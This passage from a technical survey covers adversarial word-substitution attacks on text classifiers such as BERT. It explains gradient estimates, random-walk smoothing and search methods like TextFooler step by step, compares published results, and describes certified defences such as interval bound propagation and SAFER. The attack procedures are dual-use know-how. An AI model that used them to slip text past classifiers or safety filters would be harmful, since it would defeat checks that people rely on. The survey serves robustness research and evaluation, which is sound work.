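*You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the subtraction doesn't change the estimate on average, because the gradient of log P averages to zero, and so does any constant multiple of it. In that paper, a model learns to choose where to split text into tokens, and the plain estimate was too noisy for it to learn efficiently.

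*Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) had a similar problem when choosing words for a prompt, and also reduced the variance. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) gives a formula for such a correction. It subtracts the mean loss of the I sampled texts from each text's loss, adds up the contributions and divides by I − 1 instead of I to compensate for including each text's own loss in the mean.

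Each draw takes one run of the model, and the same draws can be used to estimate the effect of a swap at every position. Long texts still need many draws, because the random changes to other words add noise to each estimate. Suppose n swaps have separate, equal effects on the loss, and each draw includes each swap with probability 1/2. After the mean loss is subtracted, the noise in one draw is √(n−1) times the effect the attacker wants to measure. Reliably telling whether a swap raises or lowers the loss then takes about 76 draws for 20 words and about 800 for 200. Testing each swap separately would take only 20 or 200 runs, plus one for the original text, and would give exact answers. Random draws are therefore worth using only if the words interact.

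The attacker can remove much of this noise by running each drawn text twice, once with a given swap and once without it. If the effects are separate, a single pair gives the exact answer, however long the text. The disadvantage is that every swap needs its own pairs. (The slope formula printed in *Submodular Functions* compares the text that has the swap with the text as drawn, which may already contain it. At even odds, that would halve the slope.)

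TextGrad avoids the separate pairs by computing a gradient at every drawn text. But these gradients give only first-order estimates, so averaging them over texts does not make the slopes exact.

### Random walks between texts

An attacker can also smooth a discrete loss by treating texts as points in a network, with a link between any two that differ by one word. The attacker replaces each text's loss with the average over that text and its neighbours. Repeating this t times gives the average loss at the end of a t-step random walk that, at each step, either stays put or moves to a neighbour.

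Shameli and Abbasi-Yadkori (2018), in *A Continuation Method for Discrete Optimization*, shorten the walks as the search goes on, much as Norkin and colleagues reduce their smoothing width, and finish on the unsmoothed surface. (Their version goes downhill.) In the two-word example, one step of smoothing gives:

| Words swapped | Loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.90 |
| First only | 0.8 | 1.60 |
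| Second only | 0.9 | 1.63 |
| Both | 3 | 1.57 |

From the original text, the search moves to the second swap alone and stops there because both neighbours have lower averages. It then switches to the true loss and moves to the double swap. The method succeeds here even though the smoothed loss is highest at the wrong text.

Shameli and Abbasi-Yadkori justify the random walk by comparing it with an ideal transformation. For an attacker raising the loss, the ideal would give each text either its own value or its best neighbour's value minus a small penalty, whichever is higher. Repeating this enough times would let a simple climb reach the best text from any starting point, without changing which text is best. Computing the transformation takes too much computation, but they prove that one step of a random walk is its best affine approximation, meaning the best that uses only weighted sums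 and constants. The proof expands the transformation around a loss of zero everywhere and lets the penalty shrink to zero, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the approximation, as the misplaced peak in the example shows.

The walk removes some kinds of variation faster than others. Suppose 20 words have one substitute each. One step keeps 90% of the variation that comes from words acting separately, 81% of a pure interaction between two words and 5% of one among ten. Five steps keep 61%, 35% and almost nothing. The walk therefore smooths away interactions among many words much as Gaussian noise smooths away fine ripples, so it will hide an adversarial text that depends on ten exact choices.

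The number of losses needed grows quickly with the number of substitutes. A 20-word text with 15 substitutes per word has 300 neighbours. To compare its smoothed loss with theirs exactly, even for a one-step random walk, the attacker needs the losses of all 43,051 texts within two swaps. Shameli and Abbasi-Yadkori avoid this by running a single random walk from each text they compare, but the result can be very noisy. If the two-word example had 18 more words with one harmless substitute each, the smoothed loss would rise only from 0.986 to 1.005 on the way to the second swap, and one walk from each text would rarely be enough to detect that difference.

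Their experiments searched for similar images, and the search needed fewer restarts with smoothing than without it. Their network linked each image to its 30 nearest neighbours, so a single step could change the distance to the target only a little. There is no such limit on how much swapping one word can change a classifier's loss.

A random walk over texts doesn't always smooth the loss. *LBA* (2026), an attack with access only to the predicted labels, explores possible texts by proposing random synonym swaps and accepting or rejecting each one. It does not average the loss over those texts.

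### When the draws change the meaning

Many random swaps often turn a sentence into a different statement, whereas an image can stay recognisable under wide noise. If each swap independently had a 5% chance of changing the meaning, about 10% of texts with two swaps would have a changed meaning, and about 40% of texts with ten. The share could be higher if the substitutes clash with each other.

Swaps that turn a positive review into a negative one raise the loss even when the classifier labels the new text correctly, so the average slopes favour words that reverse the meaning. Taking more draws reduces the noise in the average but doesn't remove this bias.

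Keeping the number of swaps low reduces the problem but weakens the signal. In the two-word example at p = q = 0.1, the slopes are still positive, at +0.03 and +0.13. In a 20-word text, that probability gives an average of two swaps per draw. To get the sign of the smaller slope right 98% of the time, the attacker would need about 2,100 pairs of texts with and without the swap, compared with six pairs at p = q = 0.5. There may therefore be no swap probability that both preserves the meaning and reveals useful interactions from a reasonable number of texts.

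Researchers have also tried smoothing over small random changes to a model's parameters, which leaves the text itself unchanged.

### Experiments on text classifiers

The closest direct test is *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which attacks a group of substitute models, collects about 40 candidate texts and tries the best ten on the target model. It ranks the candidates using the idea of flat regions, borrowed from image attacks. It replaces some of a candidate's changed words, one at a time, with close synonyms and averages the substitute models' scores over the resulting texts.

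This averaging made almost no difference. Against BERT on AG News, the success rate was 58.4% without it and 58.8% with it, a difference of about two of the 500 texts tested. On Yelp it was 93.0% either way. The paper's ablation table lists 99.1% for the full method on Yelp, which would be an improvement, but the main results and the parameter test both list 93.0%. The main results list 99.1% for IMDB, so the 99.1% for Yelp is probably a copying error.

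The test was also weak. Liu and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 2% of the text's length, rounded up, so a 40-word news item gets only one neighbour. Raising the share to 30% didn't help on either dataset. But the averaging was only used to choose among finished candidates, and it might matter more if it guided the search that produces them.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the score-function estimate to train a network that proposes replacement words. During training, the network changes words at random positions, and its reward is the fall in the target model's confidence in the correct label. Measuring that fall from the model's confidence on the original text also helps reduce the estimate's variance, much as subtracting a mean loss does.

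Chen and colleagues tested the attack on BERT classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the SNLI dataset, accuracy under attack was 5.73% when the network proposing replacements was untrained and 2.03% after training. On two sets of MNLI examples, training lowered accuracy from 3.00% to 0.90% and from 2.10% to 0.80%. Training on average effects therefore produced better proposals, but the final attack picks the most influential words and tests the proposals greedily. The researchers didn't train a version on single replacements, so their results don't show whether averaging over several random changes was useful. The attack also has no explicit check on grammar, and one of its published examples replaces a full stop with the letter "g".

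*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to following the average for a single text. Its attack starts with equal probabilities for every position and for every substitute at a position. In each round, it uses these probabilities to draw word changes, makes them one after another and runs the classifier after each. If none of the changed texts fools the classifier, the attack uses the drops in confidence to update the probabilities. It needed fewer queries than three other searches using the same candidate words. On film-review sentences, it averaged 93 queries against 101 for greedy search, 84 against 366 for a genetic search, and 81 against 178 for a search with a swarm of candidate texts. It also had higher success rates.

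Some of this success may come from random sampling alone. The attack can change up to a quarter of the words, so a 20-word sentence allows five changes per round, and 84 queries cover only about 17 rounds. Zang and colleagues do not report a comparison with a version that keeps the probabilities equal throughout, which would show how much the updates contribute.

*TextHacker* (2022) learns from random changes more roughly. It changes several words at once and, if the text still fools the classifier, rewards every replacement in that text. A word's total reward is loosely related to its average effect, but the attack doesn't estimate the slopes of F.

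In an earlier study, *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried to maximise the average chance of success over random word changes. With 500 possible replacements at each of five positions, the exact average has about 3 × 10¹³ terms. They considered score-function methods but chose Gumbel-softmax mixtures, which they report had lower variance and worked better. A greedy search had the highest success rate of all their attacks, while the learned distribution required far fewer runs of the model. The greedy search's higher success rate is only weak evidence against averaging over actual texts, because the learned attack used mixtures and had to propose changes for new texts without searching each one.

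The most encouraging result is still that TextGrad does worse without random sampling of texts, although TextGrad averages local gradients, not losses. A direct test would compare two attacks with the same candidate words and the same number of model runs, one following the estimated slopes of F for each text and the other testing swaps on the text itself. None of these experiments includes that comparison.

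## Do searches without gradients do better, and what does a failed attack prove?

Many of the best-known attacks on text classifiers try real substitutions and keep the ones that work, without computing a gradient. These searches often do about as well as gradient attacks, and when the rules permit only a few words, repeated random choices do nearly as well as either. A failed attack shows only that one search found no error under its own rules. To rule out errors, the defender must check every permitted text or prove a bound that covers them all.

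### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, the query-only attack of Jin and colleagues, first ranks the words by how much the model's confidence in the correct label drops when each one is deleted. If deleting a word changes the prediction, the attack adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that drop.

For example, a classifier might be 80% sure that "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" is negative (the figures are invented). Deleting "effort" lowers its confidence to 74%, so the importance of "effort" is 0.06. Deleting "routine" lowers it to 35%, which changes the answer to positive. The importance of "routine" is therefore 0.90, the 0.45 fall in confidence in "negative" plus the 0.45 rise in confidence in "positive".

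The attack then skips common function words and works down the ranking. At each word it takes these steps:

1. Collect up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's. The embeddings come from a table adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
2. Drop any word that is a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining word into the sentence, and drop it if a model that compares whole sentences finds the result too different.
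4. Run the classifier on the sentences that are left.

If any replacement changes the model's answer, the attack picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word, never returning to an earlier one.

Deleting a word shows what it contributes now, but not what a replacement could do. For example, "pleasing" supports the wrong label, so deleting it might raise the model's confidence in the correct label to 90%. TextFooler would then try "pleasing" last, even if a more enthusiastic synonym would change the model's answer at once.

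The method still works well. On IMDB film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using 1,134 queries per review. A convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to zero.

### Searches that look further

Full greedy search tests every substitute at every position, makes the best single change, and then repeats. With 15 substitutes per word, changing 40 words of a 200-word review this way takes 108,300 runs of the model. Working through 40 words in order of importance takes about 800 runs.

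Beam search keeps the best b texts after each round instead of only one, so a change that looks second best can still lead to the best pair of changes. Genetic search keeps a population of texts. In each round it picks a random position in each text and makes the best replacement there. It then combines pairs of texts, choosing more successful texts more often and taking each word from one parent or the other. Particle-swarm search also keeps a population. Each text changes partly at random and partly by copying words from its own best earlier version and from the best text the population has found.

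Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared these searches under equal rules. Earlier papers had often introduced a new search and a new set of permitted words together, which made it impossible to tell which of the two had raised the success rate. Yoo's team used three sources of substitutes: the adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses, WordNet, and HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings down into basic units. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 500 or 1,000 texts per dataset, with no limit on queries. These are the results for BERT with HowNet substitutes:

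| Search | Yelp: success (%) | Yelp: queries | Film-review sentences: success (%) | Film-review sentences: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 93.2 | 3,668 | 78.6 | 214 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 95.6 | 19,810 | 81.2 | 632 |
| Genetic | 89.3 | 11,015 | 80.0 | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6 | 62,346 | 82.4 | 2,039 |
| Word by word, ranked by deletion | 91.9 | 364 | 53.6 | 59 |
| Word by word, ranked by gradient | 77.6 | 189 | 56.6 | 46 |
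| Word by word, random order | 72.3 | 279 | 48.8 | 49 |

On Yelp, ranking the words by deletion uses a tenth as many queries as greedy search and lowers the success rate by about one point. On the much shorter film-review sentences, it lowers the success rate by 25 points. A likely reason is that each change to a short sentence uses up more of the permitted difference, so a poor early choice is harder to make up for.

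The more elaborate searches improve little on beam search. Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and word source, particle-swarm search beat beam search by 1.2 points on average and typically needed about six times as many queries. Genetic search beat beam search in only one of the 15.

This test used the gradient only for the easy task of ranking the positions. That saved queries, because one gradient replaces a separate query for every word. But ranking them by replacing each word with an "unknown" marker and measuring the effect led to an equal or higher success rate in 12 of the 15 combinations.

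The choice of permitted substitutes matters far more than the choice of search. On the film-review sentences, beam search fooled BERT 21.8% of the time with the embedding-based substitutes, 65.8% with WordNet and 81.2% with HowNet. With the embedding-based substitutes, every search succeeded between 17.0% and 21.8% of the time.

### Estimating a gradient from real words

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) explains why that range is so narrow. The rules required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one. In an embedding table of 65,713 words, the average word has 0.72 neighbours that close. Words with at least one such neighbour have 2.63 on average, and the tests for grammar and sentence similarity remove some of those, so each word has few enough substitutes for an attack to try them all.

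Berger's team had set out to bring gradient estimation from loss values, which works well on images, to text. The usual formula adds Gaussian noise to the input. An ordinary classifier accepts only words, so they used the embeddings of real neighbouring words as the noisy points. If e is the current word's embedding, the e_k belong to N of its neighbours, and L is the loss with each word in place, the estimated direction is

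$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\frac{L(e_k)-L(e)}{\|e_k-e\|}\cdot\frac{e_k-e}{\|e_k-e\|}.$$

The first fraction is the slope of the loss on the way to a neighbour, and the second is the direction of that neighbour. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the current word is at 0, and its neighbours are at 1 and −2. If the first neighbour raises the loss by 0.4 and the second lowers it by 0.2, their contributions are 0.4 and 0.1, and the average of 0.25 points to the right. The attack moves the embedding a little way in that direction and switches to the nearest real word, unless that word lowers the loss. (The update printed in the paper subtracts d, but its algorithm adds it, as an attack that raises the loss must.)

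This is a rough estimate. Gaussian noise covers all directions evenly, but a word's neighbours may lie mostly on one side of it, and the attack samples at most 25 of them. The attack also uses its own embedding table and relies on the target model's embeddings varying smoothly with those in the table.

The researchers tested the attack under three sets of rules. The tight rules set thresholds of 0.9 for both word and sentence similarity, the looser ones set both at 0.7, and the last setting had no such tests. These are the success rates on film-review sentences, in per cent, with the average number of queries in brackets:

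| Search | Tight rules | Looser rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6 (35) | 84.6 (209) | 100 (1,112) |
| Beam, b = 8 | 21.8 (175) | 90.2 (933) | 100 (2,504) |
| Word by word, ranked by deletion | 17.0 (30) | 78.8 (68) | 99.8 (148) |
| Estimated gradient | 20.4 (33) | 60.5 (66) | 97.9 (119) |
| Repeated random choice | 17.3 (15) | 63.9 (18) | 98.7 (16) |

Berger and colleagues conclude that the estimated gradient does not help under tight rules and helps slightly in larger search spaces. In the table, the slight benefit is fewer queries. Without rules, the attack needs about a fifth fewer than the word-by-word search, but its success rate is also two percentage points lower. Under the looser rules, it does clearly worse than the word-by-word search with about the same number of queries, perhaps partly because it samples only ten neighbours per word in that setting and misses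 some good ones.

In many cases the attack may not use the estimate. If one of the sampled neighbours already changes the answer, the attack returns that neighbour and stops.

Repeated random choice does surprisingly well. It goes through the sentence repeatedly, tries a random neighbour at each position, and keeps it if the loss doesn't fall. Without rules, it fooled BERT 98.7% of the time with 16 queries, but it changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 16.4% for the word-by-word search.

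### Comparing attacks that follow different rules

Gaiński and Bałazy ran three query-only attacks beside GBDA and MANGO, which use gradients to search through mixtures of words. BAE, like BERT-Attack, takes its candidate words from BERT's own predictions. These are the accuracies that each attack left, in per cent, with queries in brackets:

| Attack | Uses gradients | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
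| TextFooler | No | 16.2 (334) | 0.6 (761) | 4.5 (495) |
| BERT-Attack | No | 20.1 (620) | 0.6 (900) | 1.9 (665) |
| BAE | No | 12.6 (424) | 0.2 (651) | 2.8 (501) |
| GBDA | Yes | 12.9 (1,098) | 6.3 (1,082) | 4.5 (1,101) |
| MANGO | Yes | 2.7 (496) | 0.3 (1,647) | 8.5 (1,128) |

MANGO clearly wins on AG News and clearly loses on Yelp. On IMDB, the results for MANGO, BAE, TextFooler and BERT-Attack differ by at most four texts out of 1,000.

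However, the attacks were solving different problems. Unlike TextFooler, MANGO isn't limited to near-synonyms. The query-only attacks also stop as soon as the model's answer changes, which keeps the text close to the original, while MANGO tries to make the model wrong by a wide margin. On IMDB, the model gave the correct label an average probability of 34.1% on TextFooler's texts and 0.7% on MANGO's, but TextFooler's texts were more similar to the originals.

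Query counts are also an imperfect way to compare attacks. A query that returns a gradient takes more computation than one that returns only a prediction, and many attackers can't get gradients at all. Yoo and colleagues also average queries over successful attacks only, so a search that fails on hard texts can still have a low average.

Even the same attack can produce very different results. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 13.6% in its own paper and to 0.6% in Gaiński and Bałazy's tests. They had lowered the attack's sentence-similarity threshold to 0.2, which probably explains much of the difference.

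In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 stands for "agree" and 5 for "strongly agree". The average score was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for a genetic attack. In one example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They then tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. With the same search, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They also found that the genetic search beats TextFooler's search when both follow the same rules, although the published success rates had suggested the opposite.

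Loose rules are a problem in other attacks too. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tested nine word-based attacks on 378 people, who gave the correct label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones.

Newer benchmarks compare searches using equal amounts of computation, though not on text classifiers. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) tested 14 methods this way on making large language models produce chosen outputs. The best method without gradients had an average rank of about 5, close to a standard gradient method at about 4.5. But the top-ranked method, at about 3, differs from the best gradient-free one only in using the gradient instead of random numbers, so the gradient did help when everything else stayed the same. GBDA and another relaxation ranked below most of the other methods.

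How an attack uses the gradient may matter as much as whether it has one. In the image-prompt experiments of Williams and colleagues, a method that used the gradient to shortlist candidates and then checked each one exactly did little better than random search. A third method updated a continuous point in small steps that accumulated, computing each gradient at the nearest real text. It started more slowly, but within 100 of its 3,000 steps, the texts it recovered were closer to the originals than those from either of the other methods.

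### What a failed attack leaves open

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of texts that it gets right in every permitted version. An attack can only lower the estimate, one discovered error at a time, so the accuracy it leaves is an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular text can alter the answer. The share of texts that the model gets right and that have such a proof is a lower bound:

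$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

For very short texts and few changes, a computer can check every version and find the true value. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for sentences from film reviews with up to three changes. One set of models read characters, and the permitted changes were typos with a neighbouring key. The other set read words, and the changes were synonyms. These are the accuracies in per cent:

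| Model and training | No attack | HotFlip attack | Every permitted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Characters, on HotFlip examples | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Characters, with interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Words, ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Words, on HotFlip examples | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Words, with interval bounds | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

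Testing the character models only with HotFlip would favor the one trained on HotFlip examples, which scores 74.9%. In the full check, however, that model is right on every version of only 25.8% of the sentences. It had learned to resist one search, but other typos still fooled it, such as "sern" for "seen".

For the word models, the attack comes within about two points of the true figure. But these problems were small, and the largest had 5,136 permitted texts, compared with 1.4 million for characters. A longer review with more synonyms per word has too many versions to check them all, so nobody can measure how much an attack on it misses.

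An attack can also fail because of its own limitations. Its gradients may be useless, as they are against image defences that hide them, or its rules may leave it no changes to try. In the task of judging whether a sentence follows from a premise, Gaiński and Bałazy let TextFooler change only the premise. It produced no adversarial examples, so the model kept its full 94.7% accuracy. BERT-Attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 3.9%.

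### Certificates from interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method behind the third kind of training in the table, covers all permitted texts with a single calculation. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) take the embeddings of all the words in a word's candidate set and record the lowest and highest value in each dimension. These ranges define a box that contains every candidate. They then compute the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce from the previous layer's ranges. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case within the final ranges, no combination of candidates can change the prediction.

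The method can fail to prove that a robust text is robust, because the box also contains points that are not words. Suppose "pleasing" has the embedding (0.6, 0.2) and "satisfying" has (0.9, 0.1), and a network adds the first number to three times the second. Both words give 1.2. But the box runs from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first number and from 0.1 to 0.2 in the second, so the bounds are 0.9 and 1.5. If the classifier is right whenever the result is above 1, both words are safe, but the method can't prove it. The lower bound of 0.9 comes from the corner (0.6, 0.1), which belongs to neither word. Further layers can loosen the bounds more.

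Jia's team therefore trained their models to keep the worst-case loss low, which also tightens the bounds. On IMDB, where a typical review had about 10³¹ permitted versions, they attacked 1,000 reviews with a genetic search and computed certificates for the same reviews. The convolutional network trained this way classified 75.0% of the reviews correctly under attack, and 74.2% had certificates. Its true robust accuracy on those reviews is between these two figures, because for eight reviews the search found no successful attack but no certificate rules one out.

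They trained another network on four random variations of each review. It kept 35.2% accuracy under attack, but only 0.3% of the reviews had certificates. For the 349 reviews that survived the attack without a certificate, either the attack missed an error or the bounds were too loose, and the attack score alone doesn't show which.

Computing the certificates also took five seconds for all 1,000 reviews, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

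Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen as networks get deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) confirmed this for BERT, where the bounds were too loose to use.

### Certificates from random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapts randomised smoothing to text and works with any classifier, including BERT. It replaces each word with one chosen at random from a set of up to 100 related words, runs the classifier on many texts altered this way, and returns the most common label.

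Suppose an attacker replaces a word with a synonym. The defence then draws from the synonym's set instead of the original word's. If the two sets share 95 of their 100 words, the random draws can be matched so that they agree 95% of the time. When the draws agree at every changed word, the classifier sees the same text and casts the same vote. If q_i is the smallest overlap between the set of word i and the set of any of its synonyms, the vote share of any label can change by at most

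$$Q = 1-\prod_i q_i ,$$

where the product covers the words that the attacker may change, with the smallest overlaps first if there is a limit on their number. The winner can lose Q and the runner-up can gain Q, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 2Q.

With four changed words and overlaps of 0.95, Q is 0.185. A vote of 70% to 30% is safe, because the lead of 0.40 is more than 2Q, which is 0.37. With five changed words, 2Q is 0.45, which is more than the lead, so the proof fails. Ye and colleagues show that nobody can get a better bound from the vote shares alone.

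They let the attacker change every word. Even if the winner led by 95% to 5%, a 215-word review would need overlaps of about 0.997. The method can reach such high overlaps because it links words by chains of synonyms, and if a chain connects no more than 100 words, they all share the same set. Their overlap is then exactly 1, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the votes.

Larger groups are harder to handle. With a slightly different definition of neighbours, Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 formed a single group, which included both "good" and "bad". The limit K on the size of each set keeps such words apart, and it works much like a smoothing width. These are the figures for a convolutional network on IMDB, in per cent:

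| Largest set, K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 88.47 | 88.48 | 88.09 | 84.83 | 67.54 |
| Certified accuracy | 65.58 | 77.32 | 81.16 | 79.98 | 65.13 |

Accuracy without any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The gap between the two rows shrinks from 23 points to 2 as the sets grow, but with the largest sets the random replacements destroy much of the meaning, and the values in both rows fall.

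With BERT, the certified accuracy was 87.35%. An ordinary BERT in the same experiments scored 91% without attack and 20.1% against TextFooler. As with images, the guarantee is statistical.

Certified figures from different papers are as hard to compare as attack success rates. *Certified Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2022, title shortened) reports 76.45% on IMDB, a claimed 7.2 points above the runner-up, yet Ye's team had already reported 87.35%. The models or the permitted synonyms presumably differ. The 2022 paper also criticises SAFER for linking unrelated words, and found that it had to give up 14 points of ordinary accuracy, from 96% to 82%, for some added robustness. *Text-CRS* (2023) replaces close synonyms more often than distant ones.

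All of these certificates cover only the listed substitutions, so they don't rule out an attack that uses an unlisted word. If the list includes a substitution that reverses the text's meaning, a certified model gives both versions the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

### Training on changes that no attacker can make

Defenders can also train a classifier on adversarial changes without proving anything. Running a search like TextFooler on every text at every training step would take too long, and Jia's team left such training out of their comparison for that reason. It is much faster to move the embeddings. The defender takes a few gradient steps that raise the loss, then adjusts the model to lower it again:

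$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_\theta(e+\delta)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, e for the embeddings of a text, and Δ for the region of permitted changes to them.

Unlike an attacker, the defender never has to turn e + δ back into words, so including points between words can only make the worst-case estimate more cautious. If Δ covers the embeddings of all permitted substitutes, the highest loss in the region is at least as high as the loss of any permitted text.

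In practice, Δ may be too small for that. In the GloVe table that Asghar and colleagues measured, the nearest other word is about 5.8 away on average, so training against changes of length 1 would protect most words only from points that no attacker can use. The few gradient steps may also miss the highest loss in the region, so even a region that covers every substitute doesn't guarantee robustness.

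Training with interval bounds solves both problems, because its box contains all the candidates and its bound covers the whole box. This works only if the boxes are fairly small. Jia's team added a layer that learns to rearrange the embeddings before the boxes are computed. Without that layer, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy.

In the TextGrad tests, training on altered embeddings protected BERT much less than training on word substitutions, which fits the idea that small embedding changes don't prepare a model for whole-word changes. But the 50.6% accuracy from training on word substitutions is only an upper bound, because a different search might lower it. The same is true of the 74.9% for the character model trained on HotFlip examples.
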